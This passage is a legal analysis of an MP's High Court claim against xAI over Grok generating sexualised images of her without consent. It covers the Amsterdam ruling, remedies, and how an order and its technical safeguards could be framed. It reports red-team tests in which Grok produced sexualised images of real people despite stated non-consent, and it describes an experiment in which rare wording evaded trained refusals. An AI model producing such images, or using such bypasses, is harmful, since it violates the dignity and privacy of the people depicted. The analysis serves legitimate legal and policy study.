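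The ruling is less helpful to Asato on whether xAI was a controller than some accounts suggest. Jahangir writes that the court applied the logic of the Russmedia decision, but Messer does not mention it. The judge noted that xAI's European privacy policy names the company as controller of the personal data of people living in the Netherlands, and used this to establish the Dutch court's jurisdiction. xAI could argue that the policy covered its customers' data, not that of strangers in pictures customers upload. Even so, Asato's lawyers will want to compare the policy with what xAI told British users in January.

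### What each company had to do

Messer gave the three companies different obligations.

| Company | What the judge prohibited |
|---|---|
| X.AI LLC | Generating or distributing sexual images with a function that partly or wholly undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent; producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands |
| X Corp. | Offering Grok within X for as long as Grok breaches the ban on undressing |
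| X Internet Unlimited Company | Offering Grok within X for as long as Grok breaches either ban |

The order against X Corp. is narrower because X Corp. is an American company that does not offer X in the Netherlands. Messer reasoned that a picture undressing a Dutch resident causes harm in the Netherlands wherever it circulates, but that a Dutch court has no jurisdiction over pictures of fictional people that circulate abroad.

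The ban on undressing would not cover the picture of Asato with a swastika. But a bikini picture made from a photograph of a clothed woman seems to fall within "partly" undressing, although xAI could dispute whether it counts as sexual.

The bar on offering Grok within X applies only while Grok "acts in breach". Messer thought the bar justified because users could move easily between the two services, and because the X companies had not shown that they did more to stop people sharing the images than xAI did to stop people making them. The judge had found reasonable doubt about the safeguards but had not found a continuing breach on the day of the ruling, so the X companies had to work out whether the bar already applied. DutchNews' *Dutch ban Elon Musk’s Grok undressing app over abusive images* (2026) said it was unclear how this would work in practice.

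Each company also had to confirm to Offlimits in writing that it had complied, and explain how. The companies had argued that they had already explained their safeguards, which Messer considered inadequate. Offlimits can check the written explanations, but Messer did not say how detailed they had to be or let an independent expert inspect Grok. Jahangir reports a deadline of ten working days, but the judgment contains none, which makes it harder to say when a late confirmation becomes a breach.

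A company that fails to comply must pay €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The cap applies to each of the three companies separately, so together they could owe at most €30 million. The money would go to Offlimits, not the state, although news reports often call it a fine.

The court's Dutch original (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) sets a penalty of €100,000 for each day or part of a day of breach. DutchNews reports it as €100,000 "for every infringement", which would mean that a hundred forbidden pictures could reach the €10 million cap in one day. Under the court's wording, a company owes the same for one picture as for ten thousand on the same day, and reaches the cap after 100 days of breach. Offlimits would then have to ask a court for a further penalty. Even €30 million is small compared with what SpaceX has set aside for litigation.

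Messer wrote that the companies would owe nothing if they had made these images impossible, as they said they had. That is a good reply to their categorical denial, but it doesn't address xAI's other argument, reported by Cyprus Mail, that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. Read literally, the order makes no exception for a company with good safeguards that one determined user gets around. Messer did not discuss that case.

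### Whether the ban works worldwide

Offlimits says the order obliges xAI to switch off the undressing function everywhere. Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives, so xAI cannot protect Dutch residents without protecting everyone else. The foundation's lawyer, Karlijn Han, told Jahangir that the companies had to stop offering the function "not only in the Netherlands". *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports the same argument.

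The argument is persuasive about the order's practical effect but not about its legal scope. Offlimits had asked for a ban on undressing anyone in images without consent, and "in any event" anyone living in the Netherlands. Messer granted the ban only for residents. Offlimits (2026) therefore overstated the ruling when it announced the next day that it "applies worldwide" and that the court had granted all its claims. Its director, Robbert Hoving, had been more careful, telling the broadcaster RTL that the ban "could easily have global implications".

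The order's ban on undressing reaches beyond Dutch territory because it depends on where the person in the picture lives. If a user in Texas uses Grok to undress a picture of a woman who lives in Utrecht, xAI is in breach, so blocking the function for users in the Netherlands would not be enough. DutchNews describes the order as covering only images spread in the Netherlands, but that limit applies only to the ban on child sexual abuse material.

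xAI could try to allow pictures of people it knew to live elsewhere, such as foreign celebrities. For an ordinary stranger in a photograph it would have no reliable way of knowing, and refusing to undress anyone is much simpler. Asato would benefit from a general refusal of that kind, but only by accident. She lives in Britain, and xAI would not breach the Dutch order by letting Grok undress her.

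The Dutch order protects millions of people whom xAI can't identify, which pushes the company towards one rule for everybody. The order Asato seeks would protect only her. xAI could learn to recognise her face, so it might comply by blocking pictures of her and leaving Grok unchanged for everyone else.

### After the ruling

There appear to be no public reports of an appeal, and Golunova's (2026) legal note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, does not mention one. The time limit for appealing against a *kort geding* ruling is normally four weeks, which would have expired in late April. An appeal would not have suspended the order automatically, because Messer made it enforceable at once.

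Neither the companies nor Offlimits seems to have published the written confirmations, and there is no sign that Offlimits has claimed a penalty. It may have been satisfied with what xAI told it, or lacked proof of a breach. NBC's April report that Grok was still producing sexualised images would not be enough proof by itself, since Offlimits would need a picture of somebody living in the Netherlands. Under Dutch law, a penalty of this kind also lapses six months after it falls due unless the claimant takes formal steps to preserve it.

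xAI's November statement described a blanket refusal of explicit pictures, which is close to what Offlimits believes the order requires. But xAI was also under pressure from regulators and other courts, so the Dutch ruling may not have been the reason for the refusal.

The European Parliament backed a ban on AI "nudifier" tools on the day of the Amsterdam ruling, and the EU's ban took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules on AI or should enforce the ones it has. The ban, which does not apply in Britain, means that people in the Netherlands no longer depend only on Offlimits to detect breaches and pursue them in court.

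## Whether the High Court would grant an order

Even if Asato proved a breach, the High Court could refuse to make an order, because its powers to do so are discretionary. Section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018 says a court "may" make a compliance order, and section 37 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 allows the High Court to grant an injunction where that is "just and convenient". A judge could therefore find xAI liable and award damages without ordering any change to Grok.

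### The two powers

The reports of Asato's claim mention only section 167 as the legal basis for the order, but a judge who upheld her privacy claim could also grant an injunction.

| | Compliance order (section 167) | Injunction (section 37) |
|---|---|---|
| What Asato must prove | An infringement of her data protection rights | A legal wrong, including misuse of private information, that xAI has committed or threatens to commit |
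| Whom it binds | The controller, or a company processing data on its behalf | The defendant; outsiders who knowingly help it disobey can also be in contempt |
| What it is for | Securing compliance with data protection law | Protecting whichever right she has established |
| When a judge can grant it | After finding an infringement | Before or after trial |

If the judge decides that xAI was not a controller, section 167 would not help Asato, and she would need an injunction based on privacy. If her privacy claim fails because the pictures were obviously fake, she would depend on section 167.

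The purpose of a compliance order also limits its scope. A judge who thought Grok could lawfully make a political cartoon of Asato would have little basis in section 167 for banning cartoons of her. xAI might also argue that section 167 protects only an individual's "rights", and that Article 25, the duty to design systems safely, gives individuals no rights. That reading seems too narrow, but it gives Asato a reason to prove a breach of Article 6 or Article 21 as well.

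### Whether Grok might do it again

An order would govern future conduct, so the judge will ask how likely Grok is to make more such pictures of Asato. xAI would probably argue that its January restrictions dealt with the problem.

The most detailed evidence against that comes from Reuters. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They made one set of requests on 14–16 January, as X was announcing its broader restrictions, and another on 27–28 January.

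Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of the first 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In the second batch it complied in 29 of 43 attempts, a fall from 82% to 67%. With so few attempts the drop could be chance, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical request.

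The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results suggest that Grok would still have made something like the bikini pictures of Asato, but they are weaker evidence about the assault video. Reuters also found that the public @grok account was producing far fewer sexualised pictures than before. xAI can fairly say that it had restricted the route that exposed victims most.

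Other outlets kept finding gaps. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that a male reporter at The Verge got Grok to undress him in photographs for free in the app, on the website and in X's chat interface. In April, NBC News's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported dozens of sexualised images of real people that had appeared on X over the previous month. None of the women was naked, Grok refused or ignored many requests, and the volume was far below January's. But at least one of the celebrities shown had already complained publicly about such images, as Asato did on 12 January.

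In June, WIRED went through hundreds of public links to Grok's output and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without consent, IBTimes UK reports. Some showed full nudity, and the people depicted included a politician. Some were plainly animated and others looked like photographs.

The NBC and WIRED investigations show that Grok's safeguards had gaps for about five months after the January announcement, a period that includes the Offlimits test of 9 March. They can't show how often the safeguards fail. NBC and WIRED looked for bad examples among pictures that were already public, so they could not count the requests that Grok refused or the pictures that users made in private.

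Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, reached a similar view in June. He said the number of images had fallen but they were still available on X, according to FIPA's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). He had asked the companies to suspend the tool until they had appropriate safeguards. They declined, and he told reporters, "I can't force them to do it." Asato can use that refusal to argue that xAI will not do enough unless a court orders it to.

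By November xAI was saying it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). xAI has also sued at least three users over alleged abuse of Grok. There seem to be no published tests from the autumn, so it is unclear how much the safeguards have improved since June. A judge will need newer evidence at any trial, because results from early 2026 may come from a model that xAI no longer runs.

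The evidence also mostly concerns other people. Asato still has a stronger case than most that she is at risk, because users have already targeted her and the lawsuit keeps her in the news. She could probably show a real risk of repetition on the present evidence, though good independent test results from xAI might change that.

Past cooperation would not necessarily protect xAI from an order. In *Hegglin v Persons Unknown* (2014), a businessman wanted Google to stop anonymous abuse of him from appearing in its services. Google's barrister said an injunction was unnecessary because the company was already removing and blocking the material. The judge accepted that Google had been cooperative but held that whether it was doing all it could was an issue for trial. Because the ruling came before trial, it supports Asato's right to argue the point more than it indicates how a court would decide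 it.

xAI could strengthen its position by offering an undertaking, a formal promise to the court. Breaking one can be contempt, just as breaking an injunction can, so a judge who accepted a suitable undertaking would have much less reason to make an order. The reports of the defence do not mention an offer. If xAI is confident that Grok will not undress Asato again, she can ask why it will not promise that.

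### Damages and the burden on xAI

A judge can award damages instead of an injunction where money is an adequate remedy. In privacy cases it seldom is, because a payment cannot make people forget what they have seen. In PJS v News Group Newspapers (2016), the Supreme Court kept an injunction in place against a newspaper although websites and foreign publications had already revealed a celebrity's sexual encounters. The majority thought fresh publication would cause a further intrusion and that damages would not make up for it. Asato can argue that each new picture would also be a further intrusion that damages would not make up for.

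Damages would also do little to change xAI's behaviour. Max Mosley, then the head of motor racing's world governing body, won £60,000 in 2008 after the News of the World published secret footage of his sex life. An award of that size would be trivial for SpaceX. If the court awarded only money, the company could treat occasional payments as a cost of running Grok.

But Asato wants xAI to build something, and judges are more careful about ordering a defendant to act than about ordering it to stop. In Redland Bricks v Morris (1970), a brick company's digging had caused a neighbour's land to slip. The House of Lords set aside an order to restore the support, partly because the work would have cost far more than the land was worth. Lord Upjohn said a court should consider the cost if the defendant had acted reasonably, although wrongly, but could disregard it if the defendant had acted "wantonly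 and quite unreasonably".

The evidence about Grok's design could therefore affect both liability and the remedy. If disclosure shows that xAI removed working filters to attract users, a judge will be less sympathetic to complaints about the expense of replacing them. Other companies' refusals of the Reuters requests also suggest that a general safeguard is affordable. They are weaker evidence about the cost of singling out one woman, which is a different technical task.

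### Mosley v Google

The closest English case about making a technology company block pictures of one person also involved Mosley. After he won his case against the newspaper, copies of the images stayed on other websites, and people could find them through Google. Google blocked each page he reported, but more kept appearing, so he sued to make it block the images themselves.

In *Mosley v Google* (2015), Google asked the High Court to throw out Mosley's claim, and Mr Justice Mitting refused. Both sides agreed that existing technology let Google block individual images "without disproportionate effort or expense", as it already did with child sexual abuse imagery. Mitting described removing pages one by one as "a Sisyphean task" and thought it arguable that this was not effective enough.

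The judge held only that the data protection claim against Google had a real prospect of success. He did not order Google to do anything, and the parties settled before trial. He put the privacy claim on hold because it looked "deeply problematic" to him. That doubt matters less for xAI because Grok made the pictures of Asato, whereas Google linked to other people's pages.

Asato can use the Mosley ruling to argue that a court may require a technical solution instead of leaving the victim to complain repeatedly. Mitting said that a person's sensitive information deserved remedies no weaker than those available to trade mark owners, which must be effective and proportionate. Section 167 also lacks conditions that Mosley had to meet under the Data Protection Act 1998: serving a written notice on Google and showing substantial and unwarranted damage or distress.

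The case is much less useful for pictures that do not yet exist. Google could block a known image by comparing files with a copy of it, and xAI could find and delete the January images in a similar way. To prevent new ones, xAI would have to recognise Asato in a photograph new to its system and then decide whether the requested change was forbidden. Both steps involve judgement, and a system can get either wrong. Mitting relied on an agreed fact about what the technology could do, but Asato would have to prove the equivalent with expert evidence.

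Her request is narrower in another respect. xAI would need to check only what people ask its own product to make, whereas Google's search engine covered about 30 billion web pages that other people had written.

Google also argued that EU law forbade courts to impose general monitoring on internet companies, a question Mitting left open. xAI could make a similar objection on practical grounds, since Grok would have to check everyone's requests to find those about one woman. But in a public statement in April, after NBC had published its findings, X said that xAI already used "continuous monitoring of public usage" and filters on prompts. If so, xAI would be adding a check to an existing process. The EU protection that Google invoked was also for companies that store information temporarily without modifying it. Mitting thought a thumbnail did not modify a picture because it gave the viewer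 the same impression, whereas Grok was used in these cases to change that impression.

### Two criminal offences

Since January, Parliament has made some of this conduct criminal. Section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, in force since February, makes it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent. Slaughter and May note that requesting one is also an offence.

The second offence, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, targets suppliers. Since 29 June, according to Slaughter and May, a company or its officers can be prosecuted for making, adapting or supplying a tool for generating fake intimate images, or for offering to supply one. The offence applies to conduct outside the United Kingdom and carries up to three years in prison. Neither offence covers what users and xAI did to Asato in January, because criminal statutes do not normally apply to earlier conduct.

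xAI could argue that these offences make an order unnecessary. A user who asks Grok to undress Asato now risks prosecution, and if Grok is an illegal generator, so does the company. On this view a court should not add a private order to a scheme that Parliament has just designed for everyone, with prosecutors to decide which cases deserve action.

The argument depends on whether the second offence applies to Grok. A dedicated undressing app is plainly a tool for generating intimate images, but xAI would say that Grok is a general chatbot that some people misuse. The Independent reported that James Broomhall, a lawyer at Grosvenor Law, told Reuters in February that xAI might be criminally liable if someone proved that it had deliberately set Grok up to make such images. That would be hard to prove. xAI cannot easily argue both that the offence protects Asato adequately and that it does not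 cover Grok.

Asato can use the criminal offences to support her request for an order. If creating an intimate image of her is already a crime, an order against helping people do so would not restrict xAI's lawful business or its users' lawful expression. But it would give her a remedy she can enforce herself, without waiting for the police to find an anonymous user or for prosecutors to bring a case against a large American company.

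Her argument is the better one for intimate images, but it applies only to images that the offences cover. They probably don't cover an ordinary bikini picture, and they certainly don't cover a cartoon with a swastika. For those pictures, the criminal law neither makes an order redundant nor shows that it would be harmless.

### Satire and section 12

Section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires a judge considering any remedy that might affect freedom of expression, whether before or after a trial, to have particular regard to the importance of that freedom. If Asato sought an interim order against publication, she would normally also have to show that she was likely to win at trial.

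The section applies regardless of whose expression is at stake. xAI could therefore rely on the interests of its users, who will not be in court, while still arguing that the pictures are the users' and not its own.

Those interests carry weight because Asato is a politician. The European Court of Human Rights has held since Lingens v Austria (1986) that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private individuals. People have long drawn unflattering pictures of MPs, and some now use image generators to do it. A ban on every manipulated image of Asato would stop Grok from making satirical pictures of her, fair or not, such as one showing her asleep on the benches of the House of Commons.

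A broad ban would also stop pictures before anyone had made them. When a judge forbids a newspaper to publish a particular photograph, the judge knows what the public will lose. But nobody can weigh the value of every picture of Asato that users might request, so the ban would block some that the law protects.

Asato's best reply is that the order would restrict only one tool, so her critics could still draw her, write about her or use other software. That makes the interference smaller, but the argument is less convincing once other politicians ask for the same protection. If every MP obtained such an order against every large AI company, ordinary users would lose a cheap way to make political satire.

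She can also rely on her right to object under Article 21, which is not limited to sexual material. xAI would need compelling grounds to override her objection. Users' freedom of expression may well provide them for a political cartoon, but it is hard to think of any for a picture that undresses her.

The free expression argument is therefore more likely to narrow the order than to defeat it. If Asato wins on liability and the risk persists, a ban on sexualised images made without her consent seems realistic. The wider ban that most reports say she wants would be much harder to justify, even though she objects to the other pictures too.

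## How the order could be worded

Asato wants xAI to adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot make manipulated images of her. If the High Court agreed, xAI's engineers would have to implement its order in software, but that wording does not specify which measures to use or how often they could fail and still count as effective.

### Why the wording has to be precise

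Section 167 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* lets a court require a controller to take, or refrain from taking, "steps specified in the order", and set a deadline for each step. Judges had already developed a similar rule for injunctions. The order to restore support in Redland Bricks v Morris, the case about the slipping land, did not specify the works, according to ICLR's *Redland Bricks Ltd. Appellants and Morris and Another Respondents* (1969). Lord Upjohn objected that a defendant must know "exactly in fact what he has to do", so that he can instruct his contractors.

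Lord Hoffmann repeated those words in 1997, when the House of Lords refused to make a company reopen a loss-making Safeway supermarket in Sheffield, even though its lease required it to keep trading. In his judgment, reported in Estates Gazette as *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, he distinguished between orders to achieve a result and orders to carry on an activity. A court can inspect a finished building once, but if it orders a company to run a shop, it may have to rule repeatedly on whether the company is running it properly. Its only means of enforcement is contempt of court, which is a heavy-handed way to settle such disputes. Vague wording makes those disputes more likely. The lease, for example, required the company to keep the premises "open for retail trade" but did not specify how much business it had to do there.

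Keeping Grok from making certain pictures is an ongoing task, more like running a shop than putting up a building, because people keep making requests and xAI keeps changing the model. xAI could quote Hoffmann's warning against orders that "work only if no one inquires too closely into what they mean".

Asato has some good answers. Hoffmann called precision "a question of degree" and accepted that, when the claimant's case is strong, courts tolerate some vagueness in an order that requires a result. The parties in Argyll had purely financial interests, which damages could satisfy. The order there would also have forced a company back into a business it had left, whereas xAI wants to keep running Grok.

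Even so, "effective and permanent technical measures" would probably fail the test if a judge copied it into an order without adding detail. A technical measure could be anything from a list of blocked words to a new model. "Permanent" is also an odd requirement for software that xAI may replace within months. But judges normally settle the exact terms after deciding the case, so Asato can ask for a general remedy now and propose detailed wording later.

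xAI might raise a more technical objection about the word "steps". When the Information Commissioner's Office orders a company to refrain from specified steps, the *Data Protection Act 2018* expressly allows it to ban a described kind of processing, for example by purpose. Section 167 has no such passage, so xAI could argue that a court may forbid particular actions but not a whole category of pictures. The argument looks weak. The passage on the regulator's power explains what refraining from steps "includes", which suggests that the ordinary meaning of those words is already wide enough.

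### Three possible clauses

A judge could ban the pictures, require particular safeguards, or require safeguards that pass a regular test. The clauses below are illustrations that neither side has proposed.

A ban on the result:

> The defendant must not generate or publish a sexualised image of the claimant without her written consent.

A list of named measures:

> Within 28 days the defendant must (a) screen every image request for the claimant's name; (b) compare the faces in every uploaded photograph and every finished image with reference photographs of the claimant; and (c) withhold any image that these checks, together with the defendant's filter for sexual content, identify as a sexualised image of her.

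A tested standard:

> The defendant must maintain safeguards that block at least 99% of the attempts in a test agreed by the parties' experts. It must repeat the test every three months and before releasing a new image model, and send the claimant the results within 14 days. It must correct and report any failure within 48 hours of learning of it.

The figures are placeholders. The clauses differ mainly in who bears the risk when a safeguard fails.

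| | Ban on the result | Named measures | Tested standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a breach | Any forbidden image | A missing, disabled or late measure | A failed or missed test, a late report or a late correction |
| Who bears the risk of a rare failure | xAI | Asato | Asato up to the permitted failure rate, xAI beyond it |
| When xAI changes the model | The ban still applies | The list may describe software that xAI no longer uses | The duty still applies, but the test may need updating |

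The ban is the easiest wording to understand, and it lets xAI, which knows its own system best, choose the method. The Amsterdam order took this form and made no exception for good safeguards. German courts have also ordered AI companies to prevent a result without telling them how.

In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement by Grok (LG Hamburg, 2025). The @grok account had told a user that Campact, a campaign group, received a large share of its money from the German state. xAI had the chance to respond but made no submissions. The court forbade xAI to repeat the claim "as happened" in that post. The order identified the post by account, date and link, and underlined the words that the ban covered. Each breach could cost xAI up to €250,000. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, this meant in practice that xAI had to make sure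 its AI stopped making the claim.

Google challenged this kind of wording in a case about its AI-generated search summaries, which had linked two publishing companies to scams. It argued that the order the publishers wanted was too vague because it did not list the searches that would produce the forbidden statements. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, rejected that argument in May because the order referred to the actual summaries. Google also said the summaries had since changed, but the court replied that nobody could be sure the algorithm would not produce the old statements again.

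An order that refers to an existing output is precise, but this limits what it can cover. The Munich court refused to ban one statement because it did not appear in either summary. A chatbot can repeat a false claim in almost the same words, whereas each new picture of Asato would differ from the last. If a judge banned images "like" the ones in her evidence, the parties would argue about how similar a new one had to be. She needs an order that describes the forbidden content and uses the January images as examples.

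xAI would have a stronger objection to an absolute ban. It told the Amsterdam court that nobody could guarantee complete compliance, and a judge may hesitate to threaten a company with contempt for failing to do something impossible. xAI could add that Article 25 of the UK GDPR requires appropriate safeguards, not perfect ones, and that a compliance order exists only to secure compliance with the law. Asato could answer by relying on Article 6 instead. If xAI has no lawful basis for making a sexualised picture of her, making it is unlawful however good the filters were. The form of order may therefore depend on which breaches she proves.

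An order that named the measures xAI must take would solve much of the precision problem. The best English model is Cartier v BSkyB (2014), in which luxury brand owners asked the High Court to make five internet providers block websites selling counterfeits. Mr Justice Arnold ordered the providers to "block, or at least impede" access, according to Fieldfisher's *It's another website blocking injunction but not as we know it*. The order set out the technical means, so a provider that used them did not break it just because a determined customer still reached one of the sites.

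Those providers had not sold any counterfeits themselves, and the Supreme Court relied on their innocence in 2018 when it decided that the brands should pay for the blocking. A court that made an order under section 167 would already have found that xAI infringed Asato's rights, so xAI would have a weaker claim to the same tolerance and little prospect of making her pay for its compliance.

A list of measures also gives xAI little reason to do more than the list requires. Small changes in wording matter too. Part (c) of the sample clause would become an absolute ban again if it told xAI to withhold "any sexualised image of the claimant", and not just those its checks identified.

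The tested standard would not tie xAI to a particular technology, but it would require the continuing activity that worried Hoffmann. Regular tests would reduce that problem because the judge could check specific results, such as whether xAI ran the March test, passed it and sent the report on time. That is much clearer than a duty to use "best endeavours", the phrase in an order requiring a landlord to put a lift in good working condition, which Estates Gazette called "unusual".

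A permitted failure rate would determine only when xAI was in contempt. It may look like permission to make a few unlawful pictures of an MP, but Asato could still sue over any new picture, whether or not xAI had broken the order.

### One image after 11 months

Suppose that xAI's safeguards work for 11 months, and then a user gets Grok to make one sexualised image of Asato.

Under the ban, xAI is in breach as soon as Grok makes the image. The 11 good months might reduce the penalty but would not excuse the breach, because a company can break an injunction without meaning to. Under the list of measures, the judge would ask whether each check was running. If they all were but failed to recognise her, xAI has complied, and Asato must go back to court to ask for better checks.

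Under the tested standard, the image would not be a breach by itself. xAI would have to correct the failure and report it within 48 hours of finding out. If it did so and had passed its latest test, it would have complied. If it knew about the image for a week and did nothing, it would be in breach even with excellent test results.

The user might also keep the image private, and Asato may never hear about it. She can't enforce even a strict ban over pictures she doesn't know about, and only the third clause requires xAI to tell her.

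Combining the first and third clauses would probably work best. The judge could ban the images but provide that xAI is not in breach if it proves that it met the tested standard and corrected the failure in time. xAI would then have to produce the evidence, most of which only it holds. The Cartier order had a similar but narrower exception. Extracts in NIPC Law's *Injunctions against ISPs Part VIII* (2015) show that a provider could temporarily suspend a block with the claimants' consent without being in breach.

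### Which pictures, and how to identify her

A ban on sexualised images is more realistic than one on all manipulated images, but "sexualised" needs a definition. The criminal law's "intimate image" is too narrow for Asato because it probably excludes an ordinary bikini picture. The order could borrow from xAI's own terms, which refer to "undressing or nudifying" people and to an "intimate or sexual context", since the company could hardly argue that its own wording is unclear. The definition should also name swimwear and underwear. It should cover images of preparations for a sexual assault too, because a definition based on clothing might exclude the worst video of Asato.

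Alternatively, the order could forbid any edit that shows her wearing less than she wore in the original image. That would spare xAI some difficult judgements about taste, but it would not help when a user supplies only a written description.

The order must also identify Asato in terms that software can apply. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar problem in Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook (2019). Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a leading Green politician in Austria, had sued Facebook over a user's defamatory comment about her. Austrian courts ordered the company to stop showing photographs of her alongside the same comment or "equivalent" text.

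The CJEU held that a court could order a host to remove equivalent content if the message was essentially unchanged. Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) explains that the order had to contain "specific elements", such as the victim's name, so that the host did not have to assess each post itself. The ruling protects companies that host other people's posts, so it does not directly limit what a judge can require of a company that makes the pictures. It is still a useful guide to drafting, because xAI's engineers could build safeguards around a list of elements.

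The order should cover any image that a reasonable viewer would recognise as Asato, or that a user requested by naming or describing her, and it should require xAI to check both name and face. Checking only for her name would miss a photograph uploaded without it, and other people may share the name. A face check would also be hard to rely on by itself if the user supplied only text and the picture was a poor likeness.

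Checking faces intrudes on privacy. To recognise Asato, xAI would need reference photographs and probably a mathematical description of her face, which is sensitive biometric data under the UK GDPR. She could consent, but the other people whose faces xAI compared with hers would not have. The order should at least forbid xAI from using the face data for anything else, and require xAI to delete it if the order ends.

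The Austrian appeal court required Facebook to remove equivalent posts only if Glawischnig-Piesczek reported them, according to RPC's *Obligations to remove content*. A similar limit would suit copies of the January images that xAI could not find by itself. But it would defeat the purpose of an order against new pictures, because Asato could report one only after Grok had made it.

### Consent and satire

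An exception for consent is easy to write. It should require Asato's written permission, given through her solicitors, because Grok cannot check a user's claim that she agreed.

Satire is harder to deal with, because an order covering every manipulated image would need an exception for political cartoons, and xAI would have to decide which pictures were satirical. Users could also claim that their requests were jokes. An order limited to sexualised images would avoid most of these problems. A few sexual images might have a serious satirical purpose, but a general exception for them would allow much of what Asato is trying to stop. It would be better to let anyone with a real example of such satire ask the court for permission.

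### Products, models and countries

An order that named only "Grok on X" would miss Grok's own app and website, as the January restrictions did. The order should cover every service through which xAI lets people make images, including the access it sells to outside developers. It should exclude any model that other people have copied and run on their own machines, because xAI could not reasonably be held responsible for that use.

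The order should also avoid naming a model, because an order tied to one version could become useless as soon as xAI replaced that version. The wording "any image or video model that the defendant operates" would cover replacements, and the tested standard would require xAI to check each one before release.

The geographic scope of an order is more contentious. Facebook obeyed the Austrian order by blocking the content only for users in Austria, according to SVW's *Countries can order Facebook to take down content and restrict worldwide access*. The CJEU held in its *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) that EU law did not prevent a worldwide order, but that national courts had to take account of international law. The Munich court refused to limit its order to Germany, but it relied on EU rules for recognising judgments, and those rules no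 longer apply in Britain.

If the High Court restricted only users in the United Kingdom, someone abroad could make a picture of Asato and post it on X for her constituents to see. Like the Dutch ban on undressing, the order should therefore depend on who is in the picture, not where the user is. English judges are cautious about controlling what people do abroad, and xAI would object that American law protects some of the expression at stake. That objection is much weaker against a ban on sexualised images of one woman than against a ban on every cartoon of her. If a judge still thought a worldwide ban excessive, the order could instead ban generating the images for users in the United Kingdom and publishing them anywhere people there could see them.

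### Deletion and training

The requirement to delete existing images is the easiest part of the order to word, because a court can check whether xAI has complied. The order could list the known images and links in a schedule and give xAI 14 days to delete them. The phrase "every copy", from JURIST's summary of the request, needs limits. xAI may have to keep a sealed copy as evidence, and keeping a digital fingerprint of each file would help it find reposts. The order should cover only copies that xAI holds or can remove.

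The request that xAI not train on Asato's data is more difficult. Her personal data include thousands of ordinary news reports about her work as an MP, and removing them would not help stop fake pictures. A narrower clause could forbid xAI to use photographs and videos of her to train future image models. It would need an exception for the face check, which needs pictures of Asato to recognise her. The clause would also be hard to apply to models xAI has already trained without making the company retrain them, which would be expensive and bring little benefit if the other safeguards worked.

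### Returning to court

A final order is hard to change. Hoffmann said in 1997 that no English court had varied or discharged an order of the kind at issue in the supermarket case, except where Parliament had since made the forbidden activity legal. He also thought that problems people could have predicted at the start would not count as a change of circumstances. Anyone can predict that xAI will replace its models, so the order should specify what happens when it does.

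Lawyers usually deal with this by including "permission to apply", a clause that lets the parties return to court without starting a new case. The Cartier order let the parties do so after any material change, including in the cost or effectiveness of the blocking. It also let the operators of affected websites ask the court to vary or end it. Arnold added a sunset clause, which ends an order after a set time unless the court extends it, according to 8 New Square's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*.

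Asato's order could let her return to court if a new kind of image appears, and let xAI return if a measure becomes obsolete or unreasonably expensive. Users who want to make lawful images should also be able to apply, since nobody else in the case would have much reason to represent their interests. In Cartier, the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, took part as an intervener. The order could require the parties' experts to try to settle technical disputes before a hearing, to avoid the endless hearings that Hoffmann feared.

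A sunset clause conflicts with Asato's request for "permanent" measures. The judge could make the ban indefinite and review only the technical terms, perhaps every two years. Those terms should continue until xAI persuades the court to change them. If they expired automatically, Asato would have to keep paying lawyers to prove she was still at risk.

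## Which technical measures could meet the order, and how to test them

xAI already has some of the tools an order might require. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it filters both users' requests and Grok's output, partly by looking for key words such as "child", and checks images against lists of known child abuse material. It later added safeguards to recognise and reject requests to remove or alter clothing. X Corp. said that the first changes had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner pointed out that X Corp. had not disclosed the total that was halved. xAI gave no figures at all for Grok's own app and website.

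A judge asked to call such measures "effective" would need to know how often each one fails, and whom else it affects.

### Old pictures and new requests

The easiest task is stopping the January images from reappearing. Software can reduce each known picture to a short digital fingerprint and check new uploads against the list of fingerprints. A good fingerprint still matches after small changes such as resizing, but may not match a heavily altered copy. xAI could add the pictures of Asato to a system like the one it uses for child abuse material, though this would not stop new pictures.

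xAI could refuse any sexual request that names Asato. A name check takes little computing power and rarely affects anyone else, but it may miss a request that describes her without naming her.

An experiment in *Modal Aphasia* (2025) illustrates this weakness. The researchers trained several image models to refuse requests about feet, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The models refused most requests that used the ordinary word, but when the requests used a rare expression for the same thing, only one model ever refused. A developer who did not know the expression could not have tested for it. xAI could improve on this by using a separate language model to work out whom a request is about, but no check on the wording of a request can identify someone by their face.

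### Deciding whether a picture is sexualised

An output filter checks the finished picture, so it can catch a forbidden image however the user phrased the request, but someone must first decide what it should block. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of bias in image generation, used a filter that grades pictures as neutral, low, medium or high. An order that covered bikini pictures would need a stricter cut-off than one that covered only nudity.

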